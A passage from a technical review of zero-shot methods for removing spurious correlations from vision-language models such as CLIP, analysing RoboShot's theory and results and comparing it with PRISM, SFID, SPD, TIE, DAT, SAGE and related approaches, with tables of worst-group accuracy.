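Adila and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a landbird over water. They write its embedding as a mixture of two concept vectors, with land as the negative of water and waterbird as the negative of landbird:

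x = 0.7 z_water + 0.3 z_landbird

The class embeddings contain the background too, because the model has seen many captions that mention waterbirds and water together:

c_waterbird = 0.4 z_water + 0.6 z_waterbird

c_landbird = 0.4 z_land + 0.6 z_landbird

The waterbird score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 and the landbird score is −0.10, so the model wrongly predicts "waterbird".

Suppose the language model supplies one harmful and one helpful insight, both slightly off target:

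v = 0.9 z_water + 0.1 z_landbird

u = 0.1 z_water + 0.9 z_landbird

Neither v nor u has length 1, so each step divides the dot product by the vector's squared length, which is 0.82 for both. To remove v, the method computes v·x = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 and subtracts (0.66/0.82)v = 0.805v from x. To strengthen u, it computes the dot product of u with the new embedding, 0.195, and adds (0.195/0.82)u = 0.238u.

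| Stage | Water component | Landbird component | Waterbird score | Landbird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After removal | −0.0244 | 0.2195 | −0.1415 | 0.1415 |
| After strengthening | −0.0006 | 0.4337 | −0.2604 | 0.2604 |

Removal alone corrects the prediction, and strengthening nearly doubles the margin. For a landbird on land, where −0.7 replaces 0.7, the landbird score falls from 0.46 to 0.24 after removal and rises to 0.44 after strengthening. Strengthening can therefore make up for the support that majority groups lose when the background is removed.

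In this example, strengthening without removal would also correct the prediction, with a landbird score of 0.11. Real embeddings have been less cooperative.

### The concept-mixture model

The theory behind RoboShot generalises the example. It assumes k perpendicular unit vectors z₁, …, z_k, one for each concept, of which S are harmful, R are helpful and B are benign, meaning irrelevant to the task. Every embedding is a weighted sum of them:

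x = Σ α_s z_s + Σ α_r z_r + Σ α_b z_b

where s runs over the harmful concepts, r over the helpful ones and b over the benign ones. Each insight has one target concept. The insight for concept t is

v_t = Σᵢ γ_{i,t} zᵢ

An insight's weight on its target concept, γ_{t,t}, is fixed. Its weights on all other concepts are noise, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and variance σ². For the proofs, Adila and colleagues compute every removal and strengthening from the original x and add up the changes, whereas the algorithm applies them in turn. A_i is x's weight on concept i after the changes, and E is the average over the noise in the insights.

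The bound for a harmful concept s is

|E A_s| ≤ |α_s| σ² [ (k − 1)/γ_{s,s}² + Σ_{t≠s} 1/γ_{t,t}² ]

where t runs over the targets of all other insights. In words, little of the harmful concept remains on average if the insights are accurate, and none remains if they contain no noise.

The more concepts there are, the more accurate the insights must be. If every target weight equals γ, the bound becomes |α_s| (k + S + R − 2) σ²/γ². A 512-dimensional space can hold up to 512 perpendicular concepts. With that many concepts, one harmful insight and one helpful insight, the bound guarantees a reduction only if σ is below 4.4% of γ.

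Adila and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for removal alone. With a single insight, the share of the harmful concept that remains is at most

(k − 1)σ² / (γ² + (k − 1)σ²)

With 101 concepts and σ at a tenth of γ, projecting out the insight removes only half of the harmful component. The 100 small errors typically have a combined length equal to the signal's, so the insight points about 45 degrees away from its target.

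For a helpful concept r, the theorem states that

E A_r ≥ [1 + γ_{r,r}² / (γ_{r,r}² + (k − 1)σ²)] α_r

Without noise, the weight doubles. With very noisy insights, the guarantee shrinks to keeping the original weight.

This theorem also assumes that α_s ≤ 0 for every harmful concept. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which introduces the weights as non-negative and gives water a weight of +0.7 in the example. The assumption also seems to stem from a slip in the proof. The term for how much of the helpful concept the noisy harmful insights remove should contain the helpful weight α_r, but the proof uses the harmful weight α_s, which makes the term look harmless when α_s is negative. With the correct weight, the term is a loss of at most α_r Σ_s σ²/γ_{s,s}². Subtracting this loss from the bound gives a result that holds for any α_s, as long as α_r is not negative. The correction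 is small when the insights are accurate, but when they are poor, removal can take away more of the helpful concept than strengthening restores.

The noise assumption is more questionable. The bounds describe an average over many possible insights, but in practice one set of insights changes every image in a dataset, so an error in one of them affects all images in the same way. The error is also unlikely to average zero. Adila and colleagues note that "land" often occurs with sky and cattle in training data, so its embedding partly encodes both. By the same reasoning, the embedding of a phrase about water probably partly encodes waterbirds. Removing that phrase's direction favours minority groups over majority groups, as does deleting a pooled difference in means.

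One test of the theory used synthetic data with one helpful, one harmful and one benign concept and 2,500 points in each of four groups. RoboShot restored worst-group accuracy as long as the noise was no more than about 10–20% of the signal. Three concepts make this an easy test, because the bound gets weaker as concepts are added. In another simulation, with 12 concepts of each type, accuracy rose with the number of insights until the insights covered the harmful and helpful subspaces.

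### Results on images

The main experiments used frozen models and no training. Adila and colleagues tested two sizes of CLIP, along with ALIGN and AltCLIP, which also embed images and text together. PACS has seven classes of everyday objects, and its groups are image styles, such as sketches and photographs. VLCS has five classes, and its groups are the collections the images came from. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, first without RoboShot and then with RoboShot using insights from ChatGPT.

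| Benchmark | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 → 54.4 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 50.3 → 41.0 | 35.8 → 54.8 |
| CelebA | 72.7 → 80.5 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 77.2 → 83.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 |
| PACS | 82.1 → 86.3 | 79.8 → 83.9 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 82.6 → 89.5 |
| VLCS | 20.5 → 33.0 | 4.2 → 12.6 | 33.0 → 39.8 | 24.7 → 25.0 |
| Mean change | +12.8 | +9.7 | +0.1 | +5.9 |

BiomedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP. Its worst-group accuracy at detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays rose from 28.9% to 41.6%. The groups there are the two diagnoses, and average accuracy was only 56.2%. Counting this result, worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of 17 cases. Adila and colleagues list just 20 images for the worst group on VLCS and on the X-rays, so a few images can account for several percentage points.

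The gains on Waterbirds were large, but average accuracy fell for three of the four models. It dropped from 88.7% to 79.9% for the larger CLIP model, from 90.1% to 78.5% for AltCLIP and from 72.0% to 50.9% for ALIGN. For the smaller CLIP model, it rose slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Roughly 78% of the test photographs show landbirds, so a model that labels every bird a landbird would have a much higher average accuracy than ALIGN did. On CelebA, average accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points with all four models.

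Adila and colleagues trace ALIGN's failure on Waterbirds to its text embeddings. The harmful and helpful directions were indistinguishable when plotted in two dimensions, so removing one set also removed most of the other, and the image embeddings collapsed. Since the directions come from text, one could check for this overlap before classifying any images.

Adila and colleagues compared RoboShot with group prompting, in which the model chooses among class descriptions that mention the background, such as "waterbird with land background". RoboShot scored higher in 10 of the 12 cases. Group prompting requires someone to know the bias attribute beforehand, yet it lowered worst-group accuracy in 7 of the 12, including a drop from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN on Waterbirds.

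### Results on text

For text, RoboShot only removes directions, because Adila and colleagues found harmful and helpful differences harder to tell apart for comments than for images. They used embeddings from BERT and from Ada, an OpenAI embedding model, and compared the results with those from asking a language model directly for the class. Each cell in the two embedding columns gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent, first without removal and then with it.

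| Dataset | Source of the directions | BERT | Ada | Asking BART-MNLI | Asking ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | dataset annotations | 33.3 → 42.3 | 43.2 → 44.9 | 15.7 | 19.2 |
| HateXplain | dataset annotations | 0.0 → 14.0 | 14.3 → 21.1 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Amazon reviews | ChatGPT | 64.2 → 64.4 | 63.4 → 63.8 | 36.0 | 73.5 |
| Gender Bias | ChatGPT | 83.7 → 84.9 | 60.0 → 60.1 | 78.4 | 86.6 |

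CivilComments and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, come with labels for the groups that each text mentions. Adila and colleagues used those labels, not a language model, to build the harmful directions for both datasets. The mean gain was 7.9 points on these two and 0.5 points on the other two datasets, where ChatGPT supplied the directions. The text experiments are therefore decent evidence that removing known demographic directions helps, but very weak evidence that a language model can find them.

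Absolute performance on toxic comments was also poor. With RoboShot, average accuracy on the two-class CivilComments task was 49.7% for BERT and 56.6% for Ada. HateXplain's worst group has only six posts.

With RoboShot, BERT came within two points of ChatGPT on Gender Bias, where the task is to tell whether a text is about a man or a woman, but it was already within three points before any removal. On Amazon reviews, it remained nine points behind. Adila and colleagues nevertheless write that RoboShot brings older models close to ChatGPT on both datasets.

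Some of the weakness may have little to do with bias directions. A calibration method that adjusts the class scores raised Ada's worst-group accuracy on Gender Bias from 60.0% to 77.8%, while RoboShot left it at 60.1%. On HateXplain, calibration raised it from 14.3% to 31.6%, and combining calibration with RoboShot raised it to 33.3%. But on CivilComments and Amazon reviews, calibration alone lowered Ada's worst-group accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

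The paper reports an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy over several zero-shot baselines, but averaging the gains in its tables doesn't produce this number. Compared with ordinary zero-shot classification, the mean gain is 7.4 points across the 17 image results and 4.2 points across the 8 text results. Including group prompting and directly asking a language model as baselines raises the overall mean to only 8.5 points. The 15.98% could be a relative gain, but the individual results better show what the method achieves.

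### Removal or strengthening?

Adila and colleagues also ran each step alone on the image benchmarks. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, averaged over the four models except in the last row, which covers only BiomedCLIP.

| Benchmark | Removal only | Strengthening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +11.4 | +2.6 | +13.5 |
| CelebA | +3.5 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| PACS | +0.7 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
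| VLCS | +0.6 | +4.9 | +7.0 |
| Chest X-rays | +12.9 | −7.1 | +12.7 |

Removal accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds, CelebA and the X-rays. Strengthening contributes more on PACS and VLCS, perhaps because their images differ in style or source, with no single misleading cue that a language model could name from the list of classes. Both steps together gave the best result in 9 of the 17 cases.

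ALIGN on Waterbirds did best with strengthening alone, which raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 56.4%, whereas removal alone lowered it to 41.6%. This fits the explanation that the harmful and helpful directions overlap. Adila and colleagues say that one step alone beats the baseline whenever the two combined do not. That is true of ALIGN on Waterbirds and PACS but not of AltCLIP on CelebA, where each step alone lowered worst-group accuracy.

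Adila and colleagues also measured each image's margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. On Waterbirds, removal increased margins in the minority groups and reduced them in the majority groups, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Strengthening should increase margins in every group. It clearly did so on CelebA but had little effect on Waterbirds, and they conclude that helpful insights are hard to extract for birds.

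Making the directions perpendicular was unnecessary for the two-class image tasks but essential with more classes. Without this step, the smaller CLIP model's worst-group accuracy rose further on Waterbirds, from 54.4% to 62.5%, but fell from 86.3% to 33.0% on PACS and from 33.0% to zero on VLCS. With many classes, RoboShot pairs insights across classes and gets many similar directions. Removing the same direction ten times has the same effect as removing it once, but strengthening it ten times multiplies the component along it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which overwhelms the other components.

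### The choice of language model and words

Other language models supplied less useful insights than ChatGPT. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent for the smaller CLIP model.

| Source of insights | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA | 36.5 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 18.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 20.5 |
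| GPT-2 | 39.9 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 26.1 |

With the weaker models, RoboShot improved on ordinary zero-shot classification in only 6 of 12 cases, and all three models made PACS worse, although Adila and colleagues say that it still outperforms the ordinary method. The ranking doesn't simply follow capability, since GPT-2, the oldest of the four, beat LLaMA on three benchmarks. The prompts also differed, with ChatGPT asked to list differences and GPT-2 and Flan-T5 given fragments to complete, such as "a characteristic of [class]:". All four models date from 2019 to 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

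Even a correctly named bias is hard to remove if its text embedding poorly matches what appears in the images. In an experiment with CLIP on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues first removed only the direction between "land" and "water", the obvious choice for this dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for many concepts related to land and to water and averaged the embeddings of each list, hoping that unrelated content would cancel out. Removing the difference between the two averages raised worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%. Both attempts targeted the same bias, so the 24-point difference in worst-group accuracy came from how it was described in text.

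Accuracy on real images also rose almost linearly with the number of insights, which suggests that a single phrase seldom captures a bias well. RoboShot is deterministic once the insights are fixed, but asking the language model again could produce different phrases and different directions, and the result tables don't report how much results vary across repeated answers. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method for depending on generated cues. *SAGE* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than RoboShot.

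Some features are hard to put into words. In Snorkel AI's *How ROBOSHOT boosts zero-shot foundation model performance* (2024), Adila gives the example of a person who recognises that a chatbot's answer is harmful but can't explain why. She adds that the method does not yet suit large language models, which have a separate embedding for every token at every layer.

### Label-free adaptation

The 2024 version adds *label-free adaptation* (LFA), which learns a matrix Π to apply to every embedding. It starts from the matrix that best reproduces RoboShot's output and adjusts it to lower the loss

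L = (1/S) Σⱼ vⱼ·Πx − (1/R) Σₖ uₖ·Πx

averaged over unlabelled training images. Minimising L should reduce the harmful components and increase the helpful ones. LFA is label-free only in training, since it uses a labelled validation set to choose among the trained versions. As few as 100 examples are enough, according to Adila and colleagues, who report that LFA can improve on plain RoboShot.

The loss does not quite express that aim, however. Let v̄ and ū be the averages of the harmful and helpful directions, and m the mean embedding of a batch of images. The batch loss is then (v̄ − ū)·Πm, and its gradient with respect to Π is (v̄ − ū)mᵀ, which does not depend on Π. The loss therefore has no minimum, and every training step adds a multiple of (ū − v̄)mᵀ. After any number of steps,

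Πx = Π₀x + (q·x)(ū − v̄)

where Π₀ is the starting matrix and q is a weighted sum of batch means. If q·x is similar for all images, training adds nearly the same vector to every embedding, which mostly shifts the threshold between the classes. The harmful component also doesn't settle at zero but keeps moving towards the opposite value, from water to land, for example. Swapping the two phrases in a pair would reverse this movement, so their order matters in LFA, unlike in RoboShot itself.

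The result therefore depends on when training stops. Adila and colleagues used very small learning rates (2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷), trained for at most 300 passes over the data, and selected a model by its validation performance. If 100 validation photographs had the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds test set, only about 11 would show waterbirds on land. Accuracy measured on 11 images has a standard error of up to 15 percentage points, so choosing the stopping point by worst-group accuracy would be largely guesswork.

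## How is projection applied when images and text share one embedding space?

CLIP's image encoder turns a photograph into an embedding x, and its text encoder turns each class description into an embedding c. The predicted class is the one with the largest x·c, usually with both vectors scaled to length 1. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* that this is a linear classifier whose weights are text embeddings. Projection can therefore remove a bias from the image embeddings, the text embeddings, or both.

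### Images, class descriptions or both

For an orthogonal projection P,

(Px)·c = x·(Pc) = (Px)·(Pc)

so all three options give the same scores. Projecting the class embeddings is cheapest, because there are only a few of them and they change once.

The options differ if the class embeddings are rescaled to length 1 after projection. Suppose an image scores 0.20 with one projected class embedding and 0.18 with another, and these embeddings have lengths 0.5 and 0.4 (invented numbers). Rescaling them changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.45, which changes the prediction. Rescaling the image embedding does not change the prediction. The options also differ for a matrix M that is not an orthogonal projection, because transforming both the image embedding x and the class embedding c gives the score x·(MᵀMc).

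### Why a text direction may fit images poorly

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Subtracting one text embedding from another, such as "water background" minus "land background", cancels a constant offset between the regions, but using a single phrase does not. Even the difference may not match the direction in which image embeddings vary with background, because training only pulls matching image-text pairs together and captions often omit the background.

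*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text embeddings contain the same bias as image embeddings by generating descriptions of birds in various places and classifying them as if they were photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, close to the 38.3% on real photographs, and the paper concludes that the two biases are similar. The accuracies for individual groups support this conclusion less well. Both groups in which bird and background don't match had low accuracy with text (33.1% and 41.9%), but only one did with photographs (38.3%, compared with 87.6% for the other).

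How well the text and image directions match also seems to depend on the image encoder. Lu and colleagues found that their text-guided method worked much worse on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 image encoder than with two vision transformers. They suspect that the text and image directions diverge with ResNet-50 because the text encoder is always a transformer. However, a method that edits only the class embeddings did best in their ResNet-50 comparison. Apart from rescaling, a linear edit of the class embeddings is equivalent to a linear edit of the image embeddings, so a badly aligned direction should have hurt that method too.

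### Projecting the class descriptions

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues proposed that method in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023). They start with phrases that name the bias attribute, such as "a photo with a water background", and make their embeddings the columns of a matrix A. The orthogonal projection that deletes all of these columns is

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Because the phrases may miss part of the bias, they add a *calibration* step with pairs of fuller descriptions. The descriptions in a pair share a class but differ in the attribute, for example a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. If S is the set of pairs and zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair, the calibrated matrix minimises

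‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection, and the second makes the two descriptions in each pair coincide. Setting the gradient to zero gives a closed-form solution, so no training is necessary:

P = P₀ [I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹

If every pair differed by the same vector of length 0.5, λ = 100 would shrink the component along that vector by a factor of 1 + 100 × 0.5² = 26 before P₀ is applied. The resulting matrix is generally not a projection, and it may not map the named phrases exactly to zero.

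Calibrating the projection seems to improve worst-group accuracy considerably. In the figures that Molahasani and colleagues list for Waterbirds, calibration raised it from 45.3% to 68.8% with CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 48.1% to 74.0% with ResNet-50. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. The calibrated version's worst-group accuracy also depends on wording, ranging from 55.0% to 67.1% with ViT-B/32 when Lu and colleagues changed only the template around the words for the background.

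Spurious Subspace Mining (2024) estimates the subspace from random text embeddings instead of from phrases chosen for the attribute.

### PRISM

Like RoboShot, PRISM asks a language model what might mislead the classifier. The simple version, PRISM-mini, embeds the attributes the model lists and projects them out with the same formula as P₀. It applies the projection to both images and class descriptions, which is equivalent to projecting only one side unless the embeddings are also rescaled. PRISM-mini therefore differs from the uncalibrated method of Chuang and colleagues mainly in using a language model to choose the words.

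The full version learns a matrix P from scene descriptions that combine each class with each attribute. Writing t for the embedding of a description, its loss adds up two kinds of term:

- for descriptions with the same class and different attributes, 1 − (Pt)·(Pt′);
- for descriptions with different classes and the same attribute, max{0, (Pt)·(Pt′) − m}.

The first kind of term pulls the description of a waterbird on water towards that of a waterbird on land. The second kind pushes the description of a waterbird on water away from that of a landbird on water until their similarity is at most the margin m. Without the second kind, a matrix that sent every description to the same point would minimize the loss. The loss does not require P² = P, so PRISM learns a general linear map that is not necessarily a projection.

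Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 89.3 | 38.3 / 92.8 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 75.8 / 82.4 |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5 / 92.6 | 62.0 / 91.7 | 82.6 / 84.4 | 70.3 / 79.2 |
| PRISM | 84.2 / 93.6 | 70.2 / 91.9 | 84.0 / 86.9 | 83.3 / 89.0 |

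The learned map beat the simple projection in every column, and the simple projection made results worse on CelebA with ResNet-50. Both methods depend on the language model that writes the descriptions. On CelebA, full PRISM reached 84.0% worst-group accuracy with descriptions from GPT-4o, but only 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with Llama 3.2, both below the 72.8% of uncorrected CLIP.

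Molahasani and colleagues call PRISM data-free because it fits P to text alone. Worst-group accuracy was highest on both datasets with a margin of 0.6, and the number of descriptions also had an optimal range. But finding the best values of these settings for a new task would require images with group labels.

### Finding the directions in the images

Another option is to find candidate directions in the image embeddings and use text only to identify them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a singular value decomposition of many image embeddings. This gives k perpendicular directions that together capture most of the variation, but a single direction often mixes several themes. In one of the paper's examples, a direction combined furniture and animals.

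They therefore rotate the k directions within the subspace they span. If z_{il} is the loading of image i on direction l, meaning how much of that direction the image contains, the rotation maximises

Σₗ [ (1/n) Σᵢ z_{il}⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ z_{il}²)² ]

Varimax, a method from factor analysis, chooses the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings, summed over the directions. This sum is large when each direction has a few strong loadings and many near zero. The rotation doesn't change the span of all k directions, so deleting all of them gives the same result with or without it. It matters here because it determines which parts of the span one can delete separately.

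Zhao and colleagues identify spurious concepts by comparing each concept with text that stresses either the target or the background. They remove the spurious concepts and rebuild each image embedding from the rest. With 50 concepts and CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of only 39.0%, so the gain came from removing the background concepts, not from compression. On CelebA, rebuilding alone raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 74.9%, and removing concepts added only 0.2 points.

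### Single coordinates or a subspace

If the images have attribute labels, text is not needed. Selective feature imputation for debiasing (SFID; Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) trains a random forest to predict the attribute from the embedding. It then replaces the coordinates most important for the prediction, usually 100, with their means over the examples with the least confident predictions. This is an orthogonal projection plus a fixed vector, but the projection can remove only directions along the coordinate axes.

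Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that bias does not follow those axes. They tested SFID on CLIP embeddings of FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. Of the 100 coordinates most predictive of gender, 37 were also among the top 100 for race and 31 among the top 100 for age. Two random sets of 100 from 512 coordinates would share about 20. Age and race shared 20, no more than chance, but even that overlap means that editing one attribute disturbs the other. The top gender coordinates also changed between datasets, with 40 of 100 shared between FairFace and another image set.

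Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes to measure how much of the attribute remained after SFID and after their own method, subspace projection debiasing (SPD). The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Attribute removed | Before | SFID, 100 coordinates | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
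| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 11.1 |

SFID overwrote a fifth of the embedding and barely affected the probes, because the remaining coordinates repeat most of the information. SPD finds its directions with INLP, the method that trains one probe after another and deletes what each uses. With the directions as the rows of U, each perpendicular to the others and of length 1, SPD computes

x′ = x − UᵀUx + UᵀUx̄

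where x̄ is the mean embedding of the examples on which a random forest was least certain of the attribute. Adding back the last term is called neutral reinjection. It has the same form as P-ClArC, which uses the mean of clean examples, and it gives every embedding the same component in the bias subspace. It therefore restores no differences between people, though it can shift the balance between classes. Without it, accuracy at recognising 52 occupations was 0.3 to 1.3 points lower across three models, with nearly the same gap between demographic groups.

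SPD's advantage over SFID almost disappears in that task. Zhao and colleagues measured how much more often the models assign an occupation to one group than to another, averaged over occupations. With CLIP ViT-B/32, this gap was 11.60 percentage points originally, 10.15 with SFID and 9.94 with SPD. The difference between the two methods is much smaller than their standard deviations of about 0.8, and it is smaller still for the other two models. SPD, which hides the attribute from a probe, therefore did little more to equalize treatment than SFID, which overwrites coordinates. The study doesn't report worst-group accuracy, so we can't tell from it which method would better protect the worst-off group.

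The methods described so far fix their directions before receiving a query. BendVLM (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes new directions for each text query, since gender may affect "a photo of a nurse" differently from "a photo of a pilot". It then uses labelled reference images to adjust the embeddings so that the query is equally similar to each demographic group. This requires extra computation and repeated calls to a language model. On CelebA, Molahasani and colleagues report worst-group scores of 77.2% for BendVLM and 84.0% for PRISM, but the comparison is unreliable because they label the scores as areas under a curve, yet the PRISM figures are identical to the accuracies in their main results.

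### Shifting embeddings instead of projecting them

Lu and colleagues raise three objections to RoboShot: a language model's descriptions can be wrong, projection distorts the distribution of the image embeddings, and no theory shows that the chosen direction is the best one. Their alternative, TIE, moves the embeddings without projecting them.

Let v_a be the text embedding of a phrase for attribute value a, such as "a photo with a water background", scaled to length 1. TIE computes λ_a, the average of x·v_a over all images with that background, and then

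x′ = x − λ_a v_a

TIE subtracts the same vector from every water photograph and another vector from every land photograph, so the differences among water photographs do not change. An orthogonal projection would instead subtract (v_a·x)v_a, a different amount for each image.

For a frozen two-class classifier, TIE is equivalent to using one threshold for photographs with water backgrounds and another for photographs with land backgrounds. If d is the waterbird embedding minus the landbird embedding, the new score is d·x − λ_a(d·v_a), and the correction λ_a(d·v_a) is the same for every image with a given background.

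This also weakens the claim that the bias direction is the best one to shift along. Lu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, shifting along it maximises accuracy. But in their proof, accuracy depends on the shift only through its dot product with the classifier's weights, so any other shift with the same dot product would do equally well, including one along the weights themselves.

The objection about distortion holds up better. In the same model, an embedding has a bias coordinate equal to *a* plus noise and a task coordinate equal to *y* plus noise, where *a* and *y* are each 1 or −1 and the noise has variance 1. The text supplies classifier weights (1, β) and a bias direction (1, α), which is exact when α = 0. The published formula for projection contains an error, because at α = 0 it allows accuracy to approach 100% as β grows, although the task coordinate can classify at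 most 84.1% correctly.

A corrected calculation gives worst-group accuracies of Φ((1 − α)/√(1 + α²)) for projection and Φ([β − α(β − α)/(1 + α²)]/√(1 + β²)) for translation, when α lies between 0 and β. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the classes are equally common on each background. For β = 2, the results are:

| Error in the direction (α) | No correction | Projection | Translation |
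|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| 0.25 | 67.3% | 76.7% | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 67.3% | 50.0% | 74.9% |

When the bias direction is exact, projection works better than translation because it also removes the noise along that direction. When the direction is poor, projection mixes each image's bird signal with its background, whereas translation only misplaces the thresholds. This agrees with an experiment in which Lu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of words for land and water on Waterbirds and found TIE less sensitive to the wording than RoboShot.

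TIE, however, requires someone to supply the true background of every test image. A second version, TIE*, infers the background by comparing the image with the attribute phrases. Most of TIE*'s failures occur because it infers the wrong background and so moves the image's embedding in the wrong direction. On Waterbirds, TIE* nearly matched TIE when a small network trained on 1,000 photographs with background labels inferred the background instead.

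TIE* still depends on the choice of words. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 54.0% for the vague terms "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% for "water" and "land", and 65.3% when Lu and colleagues averaged specific terms such as "lake" and "farmland". The averages λ_a also require a collection of images. According to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, TIE's public code computes them from the target dataset's training set.

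### Rescaling the scores by density

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues leave both kinds of embedding unchanged and adjust the similarity scores. Their density-aware translation (DAT) requires a small set of reference images for each group. For a new image x, it computes the similarity s to a description of the group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and a sparsity score D:

D = (1/k) Σ r(x)/r(z)

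Here r is the distance to the k-th nearest reference image in the group, and the sum runs over the k reference images z nearest to x. A value well above 1 means x lies in a sparser region than its neighbours, so it is atypical of the group. DAT replaces s with s/(D + ε)^λ, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each class, it also averages the group scores and the ordinary class score. DAT then predicts the class with the highest group score or average.

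The exponent λ determines how much the text matters. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set it to 10 for DAT on Waterbirds. Suppose, for illustration, that an image has similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 to two group descriptions. The first is 8% higher, but a 0.8% difference in D can reverse the order, since 1.008¹⁰ is about 1.08. At that setting, DAT may behave more like a classifier that compares images with labelled examples than one that compares them with text.

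DAT updates no model parameters, so Hasanebrahimi and colleagues consider it zero-shot. But it uses 56 reference images per group on Waterbirds, including every training image of a waterbird on land. A variant, DAT*, infers the reference images' backgrounds but still needs their class labels.

### Choosing the prompt

*SAGE* describes a method that chooses a prompt template for each image, without editing embeddings or requiring anyone to name the bias. It uses 80 general templates, such as "a bright photo of a [class]" and "a sketch of a [class]". For each image, it computes the similarity to every class under each template, then classifies with the template that gives the largest gap between the highest and lowest class scores.

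The rationale is that a template affected by the bias should leave the classes close together. But the size of the gap doesn't depend on which class is ahead, so for a waterbird on land, a template that strengthens the influence of the background could produce the widest gap and the wrong answer. The evidence for the rule is that, on CelebA, templates with larger average gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models tested.

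Much of the benefit may come from finding one good template, since the method chose the same template for most images on each dataset. Averaged over the five models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.7% with the standard prompt, 40.1% with a random template and 44.9% with the selected one. On CelebA, the figures were 75.3%, 74.9% and 80.6%. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a random template did better than the selected one, 45.8% to 41.3%.

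### What each method needs and achieves

The methods ask for very different things from their users.

| Method | What it changes | Who names the bias attribute | Images or labels it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | class embeddings | the user | none |
| RoboShot | image embeddings | a language model | none |
| PRISM | image and class embeddings | a language model | none to fit the map |
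| Concept decomposition | image embeddings | the user, in text | unlabelled images |
| SFID and SPD | embeddings from any frozen encoder | the user | images with attribute labels |
| BendVLM | embeddings, for each query | the user | images with attribute labels |
| TIE | image embeddings | the user | attribute label of every test image |
| TIE* | image embeddings | the user | unlabelled images |
| DAT | similarity scores | the user | images with class and attribute labels |
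| DAT* | similarity scores | the user | images with class labels |
| SAGE | prompt | no one | none |

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the reported accuracy varies even for the uncorrected model. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is 27.6% in *SAGE*, 31.9% in Lu and colleagues' paper and 36.4% in Molahasani and colleagues'. The next table therefore uses only results with the same image encoders and, according to the papers, the same class prompts. The DAT rows come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues and the others from Lu and colleagues. "Ideal words" (Trager and colleagues, 2023) averages each class description over the possible backgrounds. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

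| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 68.5 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 35.4 / 80.6 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Ideal words | 60.3 / 79.2 | 64.2 / 87.7 | 39.1 / 79.5 | 76.7 / 89.2 |
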